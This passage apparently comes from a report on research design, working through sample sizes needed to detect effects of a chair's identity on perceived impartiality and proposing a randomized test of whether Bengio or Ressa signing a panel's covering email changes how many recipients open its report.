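- For an effect as large as the fall in *Nature*'s perceived impartiality, *d* is 0.63, and 16/0.40 is about 40 people per group.
- For a small effect, with *d* at 0.2, 16/0.04 is 400 per group, or 800 to compare two chairs within a single camp.
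- Field's survey of AI researchers got replies from about one in ten of those invited. At that rate, 800 replies would take about 8,000 invitations.
- Field's 111 replies, split into two groups, could reliably reveal only an effect larger than about half a standard deviation, even before anyone divided them into camps.

A study of the general public could easily recruit thousands of people, but few would have the firm views that define the camps. Running both a large public study and a smaller expert one would be better, though the expert study would probably detect only large effects.

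The Panel could also use its mailing list to test whether the choice of signatory affects who opens its report. When it sends its next annual report to officials, researchers and journalists in 2027, it could randomly vary whether Bengio or Ressa signs the covering email, and count how many recipients in each group open the report. Both signatures would be genuine, and everyone would receive the same report.
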